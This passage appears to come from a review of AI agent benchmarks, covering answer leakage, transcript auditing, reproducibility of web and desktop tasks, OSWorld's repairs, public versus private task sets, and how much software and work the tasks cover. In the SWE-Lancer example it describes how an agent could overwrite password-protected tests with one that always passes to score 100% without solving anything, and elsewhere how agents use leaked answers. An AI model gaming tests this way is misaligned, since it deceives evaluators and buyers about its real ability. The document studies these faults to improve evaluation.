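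The audit confirmed no case of web retrieval in the exact set-ups it covered, which is hard to reconcile with the eight AssistantBench answers. It may have confirmed none because it required evidence tied to a particular version of each set-up. It left out 29 recorded visits to copies of GAIA, a set of research questions, because a different agent had made them.

### Supplying right and wrong answers

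A log can show that an agent saw an answer, but the agent might have succeeded without it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, test whether seeing the answer made a difference. Their benchmark, AcquaBench, gives the same model the same question under three conditions. In the first, the model has only its permitted material. In the second, one source also states the correct answer. In the third, the same source states a wrong answer of a similar type and length. If the score rises only with the correct answer, the extra source alone can't explain the rise.

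The experiment used 135 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Each model got every question once through each of four interfaces: document retrieval, a tool, a memory and messages from another agent, for a total of 540 attempts per condition.

| Model | No added answer | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
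| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The correct answer raised scores by 11 to 18 points and the wrong one lowered them by 7 to 8, so the gap of 19 to 26 points between the two conditions includes both effects. The leak also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points without added answers and trailed by 0.6 points with them, a gap too small to show that the order had reversed.

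A second version divided the answer between two sources. One stated that a film was dedicated to a person identified only by a code, and the other gave the person's name. The two models tested still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct name than with a wrong one. But a detector that looked for a single source matching both the question and the answer no longer worked. Its score fell from at least 0.92 in the first version to 0.38 for one model and 0.14 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The explicit-answer detector that Wang and colleagues used also requires the question and answer to appear together, so it would probably miss such leaks.

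AcquaBench shows that models use answers they come across, but not how often agents come across them in ordinary tests. It also tests only small models on a single set of questions. But the method needs only a version of each task with a controlled source, so benchmark makers could apply it to larger agents and longer jobs.

### Reviewing transcripts

Most benchmark makers have to work with logs of past runs. There are too many for people to read, so Mohl and colleagues tested whether language models could find faults in them. They used one prompt to have the models look for cases where an agent had access to the answer, including answers in files, on the web or apparently recalled from training. People checked 333 of the 1,081 transcripts covered by that prompt.

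With GPT-5.4 as the reader, it caught 70% of the real cases. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of that share and the share of flags that were correct, was 0.50, which implies that about 61% of its flags were false alarms. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised fewer false alarms but caught only 42% of the cases. Both models flagged nearly every transcript from CVE-Bench, where the agent's job is to break into software, so looking for hidden information is part of the task.

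A review that finds nothing is still informative if it covers enough transcripts. Suppose that 5% of the transcripts contain a leak and the reviewer catches a share s of those. The chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − 0.05s)ⁿ.

This falls below 5% after about 120 transcripts for a model that catches half the leaks, and after about 75 for a person who catches 80% of them. A review of this kind cannot find a leak that leaves no trace in the log.

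Simple text matching produces even more false alarms. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can build agents for businesses, searched everything the tested agent could see for signs of the evaluation data. The search was deliberately oversensitive and produced 348 hits across seven tasks. People read each hit in context and found no real leaks. A typical hit was the phrase "ground truth", which agents had used for test cases they invented themselves. A reader who saw only the number of hits could easily have concluded that the benchmark leaked badly.

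Leaderboards seldom publish such checks. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should report its leakage checks and give a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The leaked tasks may be unusually hard or easy, so the second score would be more useful with some evidence that the leaked and remaining tasks are similarly difficult.

### Blocked sites, fixed collections and offline tests

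The least disruptive remedy is to block the sites known to hold answers and leave the rest of the web open to the agent. For SWE-Bench Pro, the Center for AI Safety blocked GitHub's addresses. It also replaced the project's history with a single commit and restored the original only for grading. It warns that these fixes may be incomplete and that official copies of the benchmark may not include them. PaperBench, in which agents reproduce research papers, instead checks for forbidden addresses after the run. A model searches the logs for them and flags any run in which they appear for review and possible disqualification.

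Any such list covers only the copies its makers know about. Wang and colleagues needed more than 30 address patterns for six question sets and still expect to have missed some pages. Hiding the Django username fix would mean blocking at least GitHub, Django's documentation site and Debian's archive, which would also remove material that programmers normally consult.

A fixed document collection replaces the live web with a set of pages chosen in advance. BrowseComp-Plus does this for questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web research. Every agent searches the same documents, and the makers can check the collection for answers before the test. The drawback is that the agent no longer has to deal with the size and disorder of the real web.

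An agent that searches only a restricted collection can still find leaked answers if the test questions came from that collection. Valyu, a research agent that appears to search mostly curated sources, opened no leaked answers on 100 MedQA questions. But on 100 questions from PubMedQA, which draws on the medical archive PubMed, Wang and colleagues report leaks in 65 cases in one part of their paper and 78% in another. It's debatable whether all of these are faults, since a competent researcher would also find the relevant article.

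Offline tests rule out search-time contamination. They suit tasks that contain everything the agent needs, such as those in OSWorld 2.0. But they don't prevent leaks from the environment, and an offline agent could still have read SWE-Bench Pro's commit history. Srivastava and colleagues deal with this by keeping the evaluation data out of the agent's environment and starting the evaluation environment only after the agent's container has stopped. One of their seven tasks uses the same customer database in both environments and withholds only the questions.

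Testing agents offline also changes what the test measures. Without web search, Tongyi Deep Research fell from 24.8% to 15.4% on HLE-149, and the explicit answers it had found account for at most two of the roughly nine points it lost. Most of the rest probably reflects a real ability to find and use information, which an offline test can't measure.

Withholding a benchmark's answers keeps agents from finding its answer key, with or without web access, but doesn't keep them from finding the public page a task came from. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of its general index of model ability now rests on private test sets or withheld answers.

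### Which tasks are most exposed

Tasks from public code, papers and competitions are the most exposed to both kinds of leak, because their answers are already online and the files that make the test environment realistic often contain the answer or lead to it. Exam questions have the same weakness when the solutions are public.

An agent can find the procedure just as easily for tasks based on documentation and tutorials. Looking up instructions is usually part of the job, but if the agent finds a worked exercise with the same files and the same result, that gives it the answer.

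An agent can't find a source page for an expert-written task if the author started from private knowledge. Once someone publishes the solutions, as Mercor did with APEX-Agents, an agent with a browser can use them the same day, before any new model has been trained on them. Tasks from private user sessions are the least exposed to search while the company keeps them private. Both kinds of task can still leak answers through the test environment. For example, later commits can reveal the answer to a coding task from a company's own sessions, just as they can for one from Django.

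## Whether others can repeat the test

A laboratory can check somebody else's score only if the tasks still run, each run starts from the same state, and the laboratory can see enough of the tasks, graders and logs to confirm the result. A benchmark can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. For example, Scale AI can rerun SWE-Bench Pro's private tasks, but nobody else can verify those scores.

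| Source | Do the tasks still run? | Do they start from the same state? | Can an outsider check the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of finished work | Usually: another group validated 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks on its own machines | Yes, if the makers fix the commit and the package versions | Only for public tasks: OpenAI could audit 731 of SWE-Bench Pro's 1,865 |
| Documentation and tutorials | Desktop tasks usually do, but website changes broke 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks | Mostly, through set-up scripts, though slow machines upset some of OSWorld's | Yes for OSWorld, but some evaluators have edited their copies of the tasks |
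| Expert authoring | Usually, if the files and services come with the task, as in OSWorld 2.0 | Yes, from saved files | It varies: Mercor released all 480 APEX-Agents tasks, and OpenAI 220 of GDPval's 1,320 |
| Live user data | Only if someone turns the request into a fixed task | Yes in MyPCBench, which uses one saved computer | Yes for MyPCBench, no for CursorBench |

Whether others can repeat a test often depends more on the agent's environment than on the source of the task. A task from any of the four sources becomes hard to repeat if it relies on a website that somebody else runs.

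### Tasks on live websites

Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of web tasks, shows how quickly such tasks expire. Its makers gathered the tasks from crowd workers and stored copies of the web pages. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, wanted to test agents on the real websites instead, so they checked a random 650 of the tasks. They found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes, for instance because a website had changed its structure or removed a feature. If tasks expire at a steady rate, a 47% loss in about two years means that roughly 2.6% of the remaining tasks expire each month, so a new set of 300 would lose about eight in its first month.

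Nearly half the tasks were affected, but some may still be possible, because an agent can sometimes reach the goal by a different route from the recorded one. A grader that accepts only the recorded route would still reject the new one.

Xue and colleagues then put together Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 websites:

- 167 tasks come from Mind2Web.
- 24 are rewritten Mind2Web tasks.
- 34 come from Mind2Web-Live, an earlier adaptation of Mind2Web for live websites.
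- 75 are new tasks on websites with heavy traffic.

The test leaves out websites with strong protection against automated visitors. This makes it easier to run, but also removes sites where an agent would be of little use to a real customer.

Agents did much worse on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager, the most widely used test on live websites. The developers of Browser Use and OpenAI's Operator had reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. On Online-Mind2Web, human judges put Operator at 61.3% and Browser Use at 30.0%.

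Removing expired tasks can't explain the drop, since that would raise scores. Xue and colleagues found other reasons. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and a simple program that ran a Google search and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of its tasks, compared with 22% of a sample from the new set. WebVoyager's automatic grader agreed with human judges only about three quarters of the time, partly because it counted false statements in the agents' final replies as true. Xue and colleagues also started each agent on a given website and told it not to use Google.

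Kapoor and colleagues later ran 22 combinations of agent software and model on the same 300 tasks. SeeAct, an agent from early 2024 that had scored 30.7% in the original tests, reached 42.3% with GPT-5. The newer model may well explain the rise, but the websites also had months to change, and nobody can rerun the original tests on the old sites. Repeating the test can also be expensive, as one run of the tasks cost between $171 and $1,610 among the ten best combinations.

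Websites can also keep working but give different answers. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) tests agents on live services that they reach through MCP, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools and data. It repeated the steps of 246 recorded solutions and got identical responses at a rate within three points of the 36% found in an earlier, smaller check. Developer tools gave the same response 90% of the time, compared with only 19–25% for scholarly and government sources that rank their search results. A rerun would therefore penalise an agent for drawing tasks on subjects whose sources change more often, so the leaderboard uses stored responses.

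A finished run can score lower when it is judged again later. In *EverydayBench* (2026), which has 77 online tasks, a model checks each claim an agent makes against the live version of the page it cites. Judging the same runs again lowered the average score from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. The comparison between agents stayed largely the same. A live benchmark can therefore still rank agents that are tested and judged at the same time, but scores from different months aren't comparable.

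Blocked access causes further disagreement. According to *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary now sometimes show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to stop automated visitors. Some evaluators count a blocked attempt as a failure, and others don't say how they count it. CAPTCHAs and pop-up banners were also among the main causes of failure in *BrowserArena*. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on live sites combine the agent's limits with the site's restrictions.

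Benchmark makers who keep using live sites have to check their tasks regularly. *PersonaTrail* (2026) describes an inexpensive way to do this. Software repeats the recorded clicks for each task, and the makers keep the task if at least three attempts reach the right page. Otherwise, a strong model is given the task and its answer, and tries to reach that answer on the changed site. The makers try to repair any task that fails both checks. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) instead commits to regular manual checks of 23 web addresses and 20 tasks. Its makers also archive each old version so that readers can still interpret earlier scores.

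Xue and colleagues promise to replace expired tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, and *Mind2Web 2* (2025) makes the same promise. But Xue and colleagues define difficulty by the number of steps a person needs, and two tasks with the same number of steps can differ a good deal in how hard they are for an agent.

### The repair of OSWorld

OSWorld's agents work on a virtual machine, which should make the tests easy to repeat, but some tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome section. The graders checked for specific pieces of a page's code, so they could reject a correct result after a redesign. They report that this lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS by 28 percentage points. That is the largest drop 13 broken tasks out of 46 could cause, so the figure is right only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed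 all 13.

In July 2025, a team of about ten people finished two months of repairs to OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says the team dealt with more than 300 reported problems, even though the lab had spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before first releasing them.

Some of the problems came from outside the benchmark. The internet-speed site speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed. The car-rental site Budget.com had added a CAPTCHA, and the basketball site NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions. Booking tasks had expired because their dates had passed. The team rewrote graders to accept changed web addresses, routed some traffic through other servers and replaced the ticket site SeatGeek with a similar one. They also extended the booking periods from four months to at least eight, so the booking tasks will still expire, but later.

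Other faults had been there from the start. One task required a purple background but didn't specify which shades counted. The makers had marked another task, changing the background in VS Code, as impossible, so when agents found an extension that could do it, the grader marked them wrong.

It is unclear how much the repairs changed the test. XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI says the update affected most of the instructions and that XLANG Lab has since changed about another 10% of the instructions. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores rise without any improvement in the agents. About 10% of the tasks still rely on live data from the internet, and by Epoch AI's count about 10% have serious errors.

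XLANG Lab also blames how people used the benchmark. Evaluators who found a fault had little reason to report it, and some edited their own copies of the tasks to get higher scores. For its verified leaderboard, the lab now runs each agent itself and publishes the runs. This also standardizes settings that outsiders might choose differently, such as the number of steps an agent can take. OpenAI's o3 scored from 9.1% to 23.0% depending on that limit.

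Even file storage can prevent a rerun. XLANG Lab first kept OSWorld's files on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked everyone's downloads when demand was high. Xie and colleagues still warn that eight tasks involving Google Drive may fail during set-up. Most evaluators leave these tasks out, so many published scores cover 361 tasks instead of 369.

### Containers and set-up scripts

Tasks from code repositories are the easiest to freeze, because a container can hold the code and the right version of every package. But the frozen software becomes outdated, so an agent that repairs a 2019 copy of Django may never have to deal with the package versions that programmers use now.

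A container also doesn't help if the task downloads something during the run. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench that found problems in roughly a third of the tasks. One of the three types of problem was drift, in which a package, website or online service changes after the benchmark's release. Freezing wouldn't fix the other two, which were faulty environments and graders that didn't match the instructions.

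Desktop tasks need a script as well as a saved machine, because the right programs have to be open at the right place. One OSWorld task asks the agent to paste a screenshot "where my cursor is located". The set-up script moved the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart. If the word processor, LibreOffice, was still loading, the key presses had no effect and the agent started with the cursor in the wrong place. LibreOffice took a minute to open for the first time on one type of cloud machine, so a slow computer could lower an agent's score. XLANG Lab changed the scripts to wait until the program had opened.

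### Copies of websites

For websites, the equivalent of a container is a working copy that the benchmark's makers control. Mind2Web's stored pages were a simple version, but agents could do little with them except follow the recorded route. WebArena runs complete websites in containers, so agents can explore them while attempting its 812 tasks. Its grading still had faults, and *WebArena Verified* describes a later audit of all 812 tasks that kept the containers but repaired the graders and unclear instructions. WebArena's version of Reddit also limited how often a visitor could act, which stopped some agents from finishing.

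*REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, uses copies of 11 popular websites for its 112 tasks. Every price, message and date is fixed, so the same action always has the same result. Testers can also add delays or errors, which the owners of a real shop would not allow, and agents can "buy" things without spending money. Garg and colleagues host the sites, so others don't need to run servers, but the test depends on the sites staying online.

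The copied services in *OSWORLD 2.0* and the cloned applications in MyPCBench give their makers the same control. XLANG Lab can also send the agent a new email at a set point in a task, so circumstances change during the test in a way that every tester can reproduce.

These copies are stable partly because they leave out much of what makes real websites difficult. Garg and colleagues removed CAPTCHAs and logged the agent in beforehand. Copies also take a lot of work to build, which limits variety, so Xue and colleagues chose live sites instead. Their benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 136 sites, while REAL has 11.

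Makers can put some of the difficulties back. *WebForge* (2026) describes older copies such as WebArena's as "sterile" and adds pop-ups, requests to accept cookies and network delays to its own generated sites. *WAREX* (2025) adds faults to existing benchmarks. Agents did markedly worse with network and server errors, even when their prompts helped them cope. They also clicked on malicious pop-ups, which the best-performing agent did 87% of the time. In one task on REAL's copy of Amazon, an agent ended up on a fake site and kept searching for a laptop there.

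Drift is harder to imitate because real websites change over months or years, so *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on past versions of websites. Others can repeat all of these methods exactly, but their makers decide which faults and changes to include and how often they occur. An agent that copes with those may still fail on a real site that behaves differently.

### Publishing tasks or keeping them private

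Keeping the tasks in a public test fixed lets others repeat it, but later models can then be trained on those tasks. Each way of avoiding this makes the scores harder to check or compare.

The main argument for publishing everything is that outsiders find faults the makers missed. Zhu and colleagues found one in SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite them without the password. The agent could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100% without solving anything, and a buyer who saw only the score could not tell.

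*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) shows how much one outsider can do with public material. Ding wrote software that reads a coding benchmark's tests and looks for names, file paths and exact messages that the instructions never mention. On SWE-Milestone, 25 of the 98 graded tasks had a test that depended on a name or path an agent could not have worked out. In 35 published runs, the affected parts of the tests failed 80.6% of the time, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without the fault. Removing the affected tests barely changed the agents' ranking but did change their scores on individual projects.

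The argument for keeping tasks private is that a score anyone can check still means little if the model has memorised the answers. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI attached a memorisation warning to GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score in its launch announcement, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can't inspect private tasks, but those tasks are more likely to be new to the model.

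Whether secrecy is worth the loss of outside inspection depends on where the tasks come from. Secrecy does little to protect tasks from public code, because their fixes are already online, and these tasks have the most to gain from inspection. Ding examined four more benchmarks and found hidden requirements in a third or more of the tasks where the instructions were release notes or model-written summaries, but in almost none where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit their tests. Secrecy therefore makes more sense for expert-written tasks. But METR had to remove or change 55 of its original 170 tasks, so experts' checks of their own tasks aren't enough.

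Replacing the tasks regularly, as the makers of dated collections do, keeps them both public and new. The difficulty is in comparing scores. If an old agent scored A on the old tasks, and a new agent scores B on the new ones, the change is

B − A = (B − C) + (C − A),

where C is the old agent's score on the new tasks. The first bracket is the improvement in agents, and the second is the change in the tasks. A leaderboard that publishes only A and B can't separate them. Someone has to run the old agent again to find C, which becomes impossible once a company withdraws the model. Newer tasks may also break after release just like older ones, as *Benchmarks as Software* points out.

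There are several compromises, each with its own weakness:

- **Outside auditors.** The owner of a private set could let an auditor read the tasks in confidence and publish only the number and type of faults. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but an auditor who sells no models has less reason to favour one.
- **Published logs.** Logs let outsiders check how an agent got its score, as Kapoor and colleagues did when they found answers in their agents' prompts. But a log of a successful run contains a solution, so publishing logs from a private set gives away the tasks.
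- **Releasing retired tasks.** Makers can publish private tasks after they stop using them. Outsiders can then check old scores, though perhaps only after companies have chosen products on the strength of them.
- **Common tasks.** Makers can keep some tasks from one version to the next and compare agents on those. METR's enlarged collection has 115 unchanged tasks from the original set, about half of the new total. But common tasks are also the oldest ones, so they are the most likely to be in a newer model's training data.

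Central testing, as on the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, ensures that every agent gets the same tasks and settings, but outsiders can't check whether the tasks are sound unless the tasks are also public.

### Checklists and audit trails

Zhu and colleagues turned their advice into a checklist with 13 items on reporting. UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist v1* allows a compromise between openness and secrecy. A benchmark should be "fully or at least partially open-sourced" and have public grading software. It should also have some protection against contamination when it is released, such as a private set, and a plan for updating the tasks. They repeat their advice against live websites in a separate item.

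They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. The results on the items most relevant here were:

| Item | Benchmarks that met it |
|---|---|
| At least partly public | 10 of 10 |
| Public grading software | 9 of 10 |
| Fixed set-up | 9 of 10 |
| Measures against contamination | 3 of 10 |
| Plan for updating the tasks | 1 of 10 |
| Statistical uncertainty reported | 1 of 10 |

As of 2025, the makers of these benchmarks had done far more to let others run their tests than to keep the answers out of training data. Some of the points were awarded generously. MLE-bench got the contamination point for measuring contamination, which doesn't prevent it. GAIA got the point for a fixed set-up even though its agents use websites whose versions it doesn't specify.

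None of the 13 reporting items covers where the tasks came from. Developers could meet all 13 without disclosing that a model wrote the benchmark's instructions from release notes, although Ding found that this kind of detail predicts hidden requirements. Reporting the source of the tasks would also let readers judge whether a private set is new or was selected from public material.

Ganhotra wants more than a one-time checklist and demands "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with a trail that includes the leakage checks, the second score on cleaner tasks, how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and how much uncertainty remains. He criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its two audits without identifying the tasks it had judged to be broken. Without those labels, other people can't check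 the judgements or recalculate a model's score on the remaining tasks. Ding comes closer to the standard because he released his software and the corrected lists of tests.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on a private test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for its predecessor. OpenAI gave no scores for other companies' models and didn't say what the tasks were or how anyone had checked them. A company could keep the tasks in such a test private and still provide an audit trail showing where they came from, how many reviewers rejected and why.

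## How much of the software and of people's work the tasks cover

A benchmark can be repeatable, open to audit and free of contamination, and still use only a small part of a program or represent only a few jobs. Feature coverage measures how much of a program the tasks use, and work coverage measures how much of people's work they represent. Tasks that use every command in an accounting program have complete feature coverage of that program but represent only a few occupations.

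Each measure also has a plain and a weighted version. The plain version counts every function or occupation once, while the weighted version weights functions by how often people use them and occupations by how many people work in them.

### An invented example

Suppose a program has 120 functions. Ten common functions account for 80% of all use, 30 occasional ones for 15%, and 80 rare ones for 5%. Within each group, people use every function equally often. One team writes 60 tasks, one for every second function in the manual. Another team collects 60 requests from users, each involving one function.

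| | Functions | Share of use | In the manual set | In the request set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 10 | 80% | 5 | 10 |
| Occasional | 30 | 15% | 15 | 8 |
| Rare | 80 | 5% | 40 | 3 |
| Total | 120 | 100% | 60 | 21 |

The numbers for the request set are about what 60 random requests would produce, since most of them repeat the ten common functions. Plain coverage is the number of functions covered divided by 120, which gives 50% for the manual set and 17.5% for the request set. For weighted coverage, the shares of use are added up instead:

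Manual set: 80% × 5/10 + 15% × 15/30 + 5% × 40/80 = 50%

Request set: 80% × 10/10 + 15% × 8/30 + 5% × 3/80 ≈ 84.2%

The manual set therefore wins on plain coverage and the request set on weighted coverage.

### Finding failures and predicting usefulness

Suppose an agent can carry out all the common functions, 80% of the occasional ones and half of the rare ones. It would succeed on 94.5% of what users do, and its score on the request set should be close to that. On the manual set it would pass 37 of 60 tasks, or 62%, which makes it look much less useful than it is. But the manual set would reveal 23 of the 46 functions the agent can't carry out, while the request set would reveal only about three.

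The main argument for testing rare functions is that developers need to know where an agent fails in order to fix it. A buyer who wants to know how often the agent will help needs tasks in the proportions that users ask for.

Rare functions also matter more to users than one would guess from their individual shares of use. In the example, together they make up 5% of use, so someone who uses the program 20 times a day has a 64% chance of needing at least one of them that day. A function that is rare overall may also be part of one profession's daily work. Frequency is a poor guide to harm, too. People seldom restore a backup or change who can open a file, but a mistake there can do far more damage than a badly sorted column.

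If the makers of a manual-based set know how often people use each function, they can estimate usefulness from it too, by weighting the results. In the example, the agent passes all five common tasks, 12 of the 15 occasional ones and 20 of the 40 rare ones:

80% × 5/5 + 15% × 12/15 + 5% × 20/40 = 94.5%

However, five tasks now carry 80% of the weight, so a chance failure on one of them would lower the estimate by 16 points. More tasks for the common functions would reduce this problem. Weighting cannot correct the request set, because it contains no results for 77 of the 80 rare functions.

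### What benchmarks report about features

No agent benchmark appears to report the share of a program's functions that its tasks exercise. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese phone applications, comes closest. Its basic set aims to cover all the "key functional points" of each application, including secondary ones such as settings. It lists 13 for the video service bilibili. But *MobileBench-OL* draws these functions from requests that users had made to phone assistants, and most are on an application's first two levels of pages. Covering all 13 would therefore mean covering the functions people often ask for, which is closer to weighted coverage than to plain coverage.

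*SpecOps* (2026), a system for testing finished agent products, counts features but takes many of them from existing benchmarks, so the count can't reveal a function that those benchmarks all leave out.

Plain coverage may be low. OSWorld, for example, has 47 tasks for the spreadsheet program Calc, whose official guide has 536 sections. Even if every task drew on two sections that no other task used, the tasks would cover only 94 sections, or about 18%.

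*OSWORLD 2.0* reports how many of its 108 tasks require each application. An application counts as required if the task is impossible without it and either the instruction names it or the setup opens it. Chrome is required for 62 tasks, the benchmark's email service for 14 and LibreOffice's word processor for 13. Of the 56 applications and websites listed, 30 are required for only one task each. One of these is Blender, which has far more functions than a single task could use. The list is good evidence that the benchmark spans many kinds of software, but it doesn't show how much of each program the tasks use.

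Agents can use different applications to do the same task, so a count of applications depends on whether it includes only the ones a task requires. 64.8% of the tasks need at least two applications or services, judging by their instructions and setup. The figure rose to 75.9% when XLANG Lab also counted applications and services that agents chose to use. A benchmark maker counting functions would likewise have to decide whether to include only those a task requires or also any that an agent uses.

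Software testers have dealt with similar problems for years. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026) measures which of a program's features agents can call directly, but it also lists several of the testers' measures. One compares the traffic recorded during a test with the formal list of operations a web service offers. Benchmark makers who run their own copies of websites could similarly record the operations used while a person or an agent completes each task.

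### Lists of functions in UI-Mate

The best account of why developers need both user activity and a list of functions comes from training. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an agent from Tencent that operates computers. Its developers wanted practice tasks that reflect what people do and that also cover the software systematically, two aims that "pull in different directions". They combined four sources:

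- existing collections of everyday tasks from real user activity;
- single steps on which earlier agents had failed or stalled;
- tasks that a model wrote around real documents, spreadsheets, presentations and websites;
- tasks for functions that common workflows would otherwise leave out.

The last source depends on what the developers call a capability tree. For each application, they list the functions in its documentation and any others that appear in training tasks, then sort them into broad capabilities and the detailed operations within them. Software matches every task to the tree, which shows where practice is lacking. If an operation has too few tasks, the system generates more. If it has plenty but agents rarely succeed, or the quality checks reject many attempts, the developers suspect a fault in the tasks or their environments.

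They also deliberately favour everyday office work, so the tree prevents gaps without giving every function equal weight. A benchmark maker could use the same tree to calculate both kinds of feature coverage. The result would depend on how finely the tree divides the program, since "sort a table" could be one function or a dozen. Any published percentage would therefore need to come with the list of functions.

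Tencent's own benchmark, OSWorkerBench, starts from a narrower list. For its imitation applications, Tencent looked for functions that an agent can carry out on the screen and that software can check afterwards, then had a model combine these into office tasks. A function whose result is hard to check is therefore unlikely to become a task, even if people use it often. The 100 tasks involve 41 applications and ten job families, with 27 tasks in sales and customer support.

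### Matching 43 benchmarks to occupations

There is much better evidence on how much of people's work the tasks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares the 72,342 tasks in 43 benchmarks with O*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and what people do in them.

Wang and colleagues used two classifications of work. The first, which they call "domains", divides work into 23 job families, such as legal work, and then into occupations and specific duties. The second, which they call "skills", divides it into 41 activities found in many jobs, such as getting information. Both include physical work, so a benchmark of computer tasks is unlikely to reach 100% coverage of either.

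GPT-5 read each task and chose every job family and activity that it involved. To save money, it read a sample of 10,288 tasks, usually up to 300 per benchmark. Coverage is then

c(E, T) = |φ(E)| / |P(T)|,

where E is the set of tasks, φ(E) is the set of different categories the model assigned to them, and P(T) is all the categories in classification T. One task is enough to cover a category, and a second task in the same category adds nothing.

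The formula could apply at any level of detail, but nearly all the published percentages match fractions of either 23 job families or 41 activities. SWE-bench's 13.0%, for example, is 3 of 23 job families. For three benchmarks, including the travel-planning test TravelPlanner, the activity figure is a fraction of nine broader categories, so it isn't comparable with the rest.

Measured coverage depends heavily on how finely jobs are grouped. GDPval covers 11 of 23 job families (47.8%), but its tasks come from only 44 occupations, about 6% of the 743 that involve computer use according to O*NET data.

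According to the paper's main text, people checked the model's choices on 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. According to an appendix, they checked 20 tasks from each benchmark, and agreement was 92% and 93%. By either account the labels are mostly sound. However, according to the appendix, the reviewers graded choices the model had already made, and people may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves. Some tasks also have no single right label, such as building a music recommendation system, which could belong to media work or to computing.

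One wrongly labelled task is enough to add a whole job family, or 4.3 percentage points, to a benchmark's coverage. At 90% agreement, about 30 labels in a sample of 300 would be open to dispute. A difference of one or two job families between benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that their coverage really differs.

### Coverage by source of task

Wang and colleagues grouped the benchmarks by subject. The table below regroups some of them by where their tasks came from. It includes the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects, and SciCode, a set of research programming problems that scientists put together.

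| Source | Benchmark | Tasks examined | Job families covered | Activities covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of finished work | SWE-bench | 300 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Records of finished work | SWE-Bench Pro | 300 | 17.4% | 29.3% |
| Records of finished work | CORE-Bench | 45 | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Records of finished work | MLE-bench | 82 | 34.8% | 19.5% |
| Records of finished work | Remote Labor Index | 9 | 21.7% | 17.1% |
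| One product's core functions | WorkArena | 300 | 26.1% | 22.0% |
| Mainly guides and forums | OSWorld | 390 | 30.4% | 46.3% |
| Expert authoring | GDPval | 220 | 47.8% | 58.5% |
| Expert authoring | SciCode | 80 | 13.0% | 9.8% |
| All sources | All 43 benchmarks | 10,288 | 56.5% | 85.4% |

The source of a benchmark's tasks doesn't reliably predict how much they cover. Among the best-known benchmarks from each source, the one based on public code covers the least, the one based on documentation covers more, and the one based on experts covers the most. But SciCode also relies on experts, and it covers no more job families than SWE-bench and fewer activities. MLE-bench takes its tasks from past competitions and covers more job families than OSWorld, probably because its competitions use data from many industries.

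A benchmark's purpose explains how much of people's work it covers better than the source of its tasks does. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench to test the repair of Python code, so it covers little of that work. OpenAI designed GDPval to represent many occupations and recruited people from each of them. If it had asked only lawyers for tasks, experts would still have written the set, but it would cover far fewer job families. The source does set some limits, since repositories contain little besides software work, whereas experts can come from any occupation.

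The number of tasks studied also affects measured coverage, most of all for the Remote Labor Index, from which the study had only nine tasks. It can't explain GDPval's lead over SWE-bench, because the study used fewer tasks from GDPval. Wang and colleagues estimated that their sample had found 28% of the job families in the Remote Labor Index and 77% of those in GDPval. They used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. Nine tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the true coverage of the Remote Labor Index is probably well above 21.7%.

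The study can't rank live user data, because its 43 benchmarks include none of the live ones described earlier, such as MyPCBench and CursorBench.

Covering a job family may not mean much, because a question can involve a subject without being part of anyone's job. GAIA's research questions cover 47.8% of the job families, the same share as GDPval. GAIA was also one of the two benchmarks where people and the model disagreed most about the labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this disagreement to tasks with little connection to a real workplace.

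The benchmarks largely share the same gaps. All 43 together reach 13 job families, only two more than GDPval reaches alone.

### Weighting by employment and pay

Plain coverage counts every job family equally, regardless of how many people work in it. Wang and colleagues compare the number of tasks in each job family with US employment and pay, but they don't calculate weighted coverage for each benchmark. Tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. A benchmark that covered only this family would have plain coverage of 4.3% and employment-weighted coverage of 7.6%.

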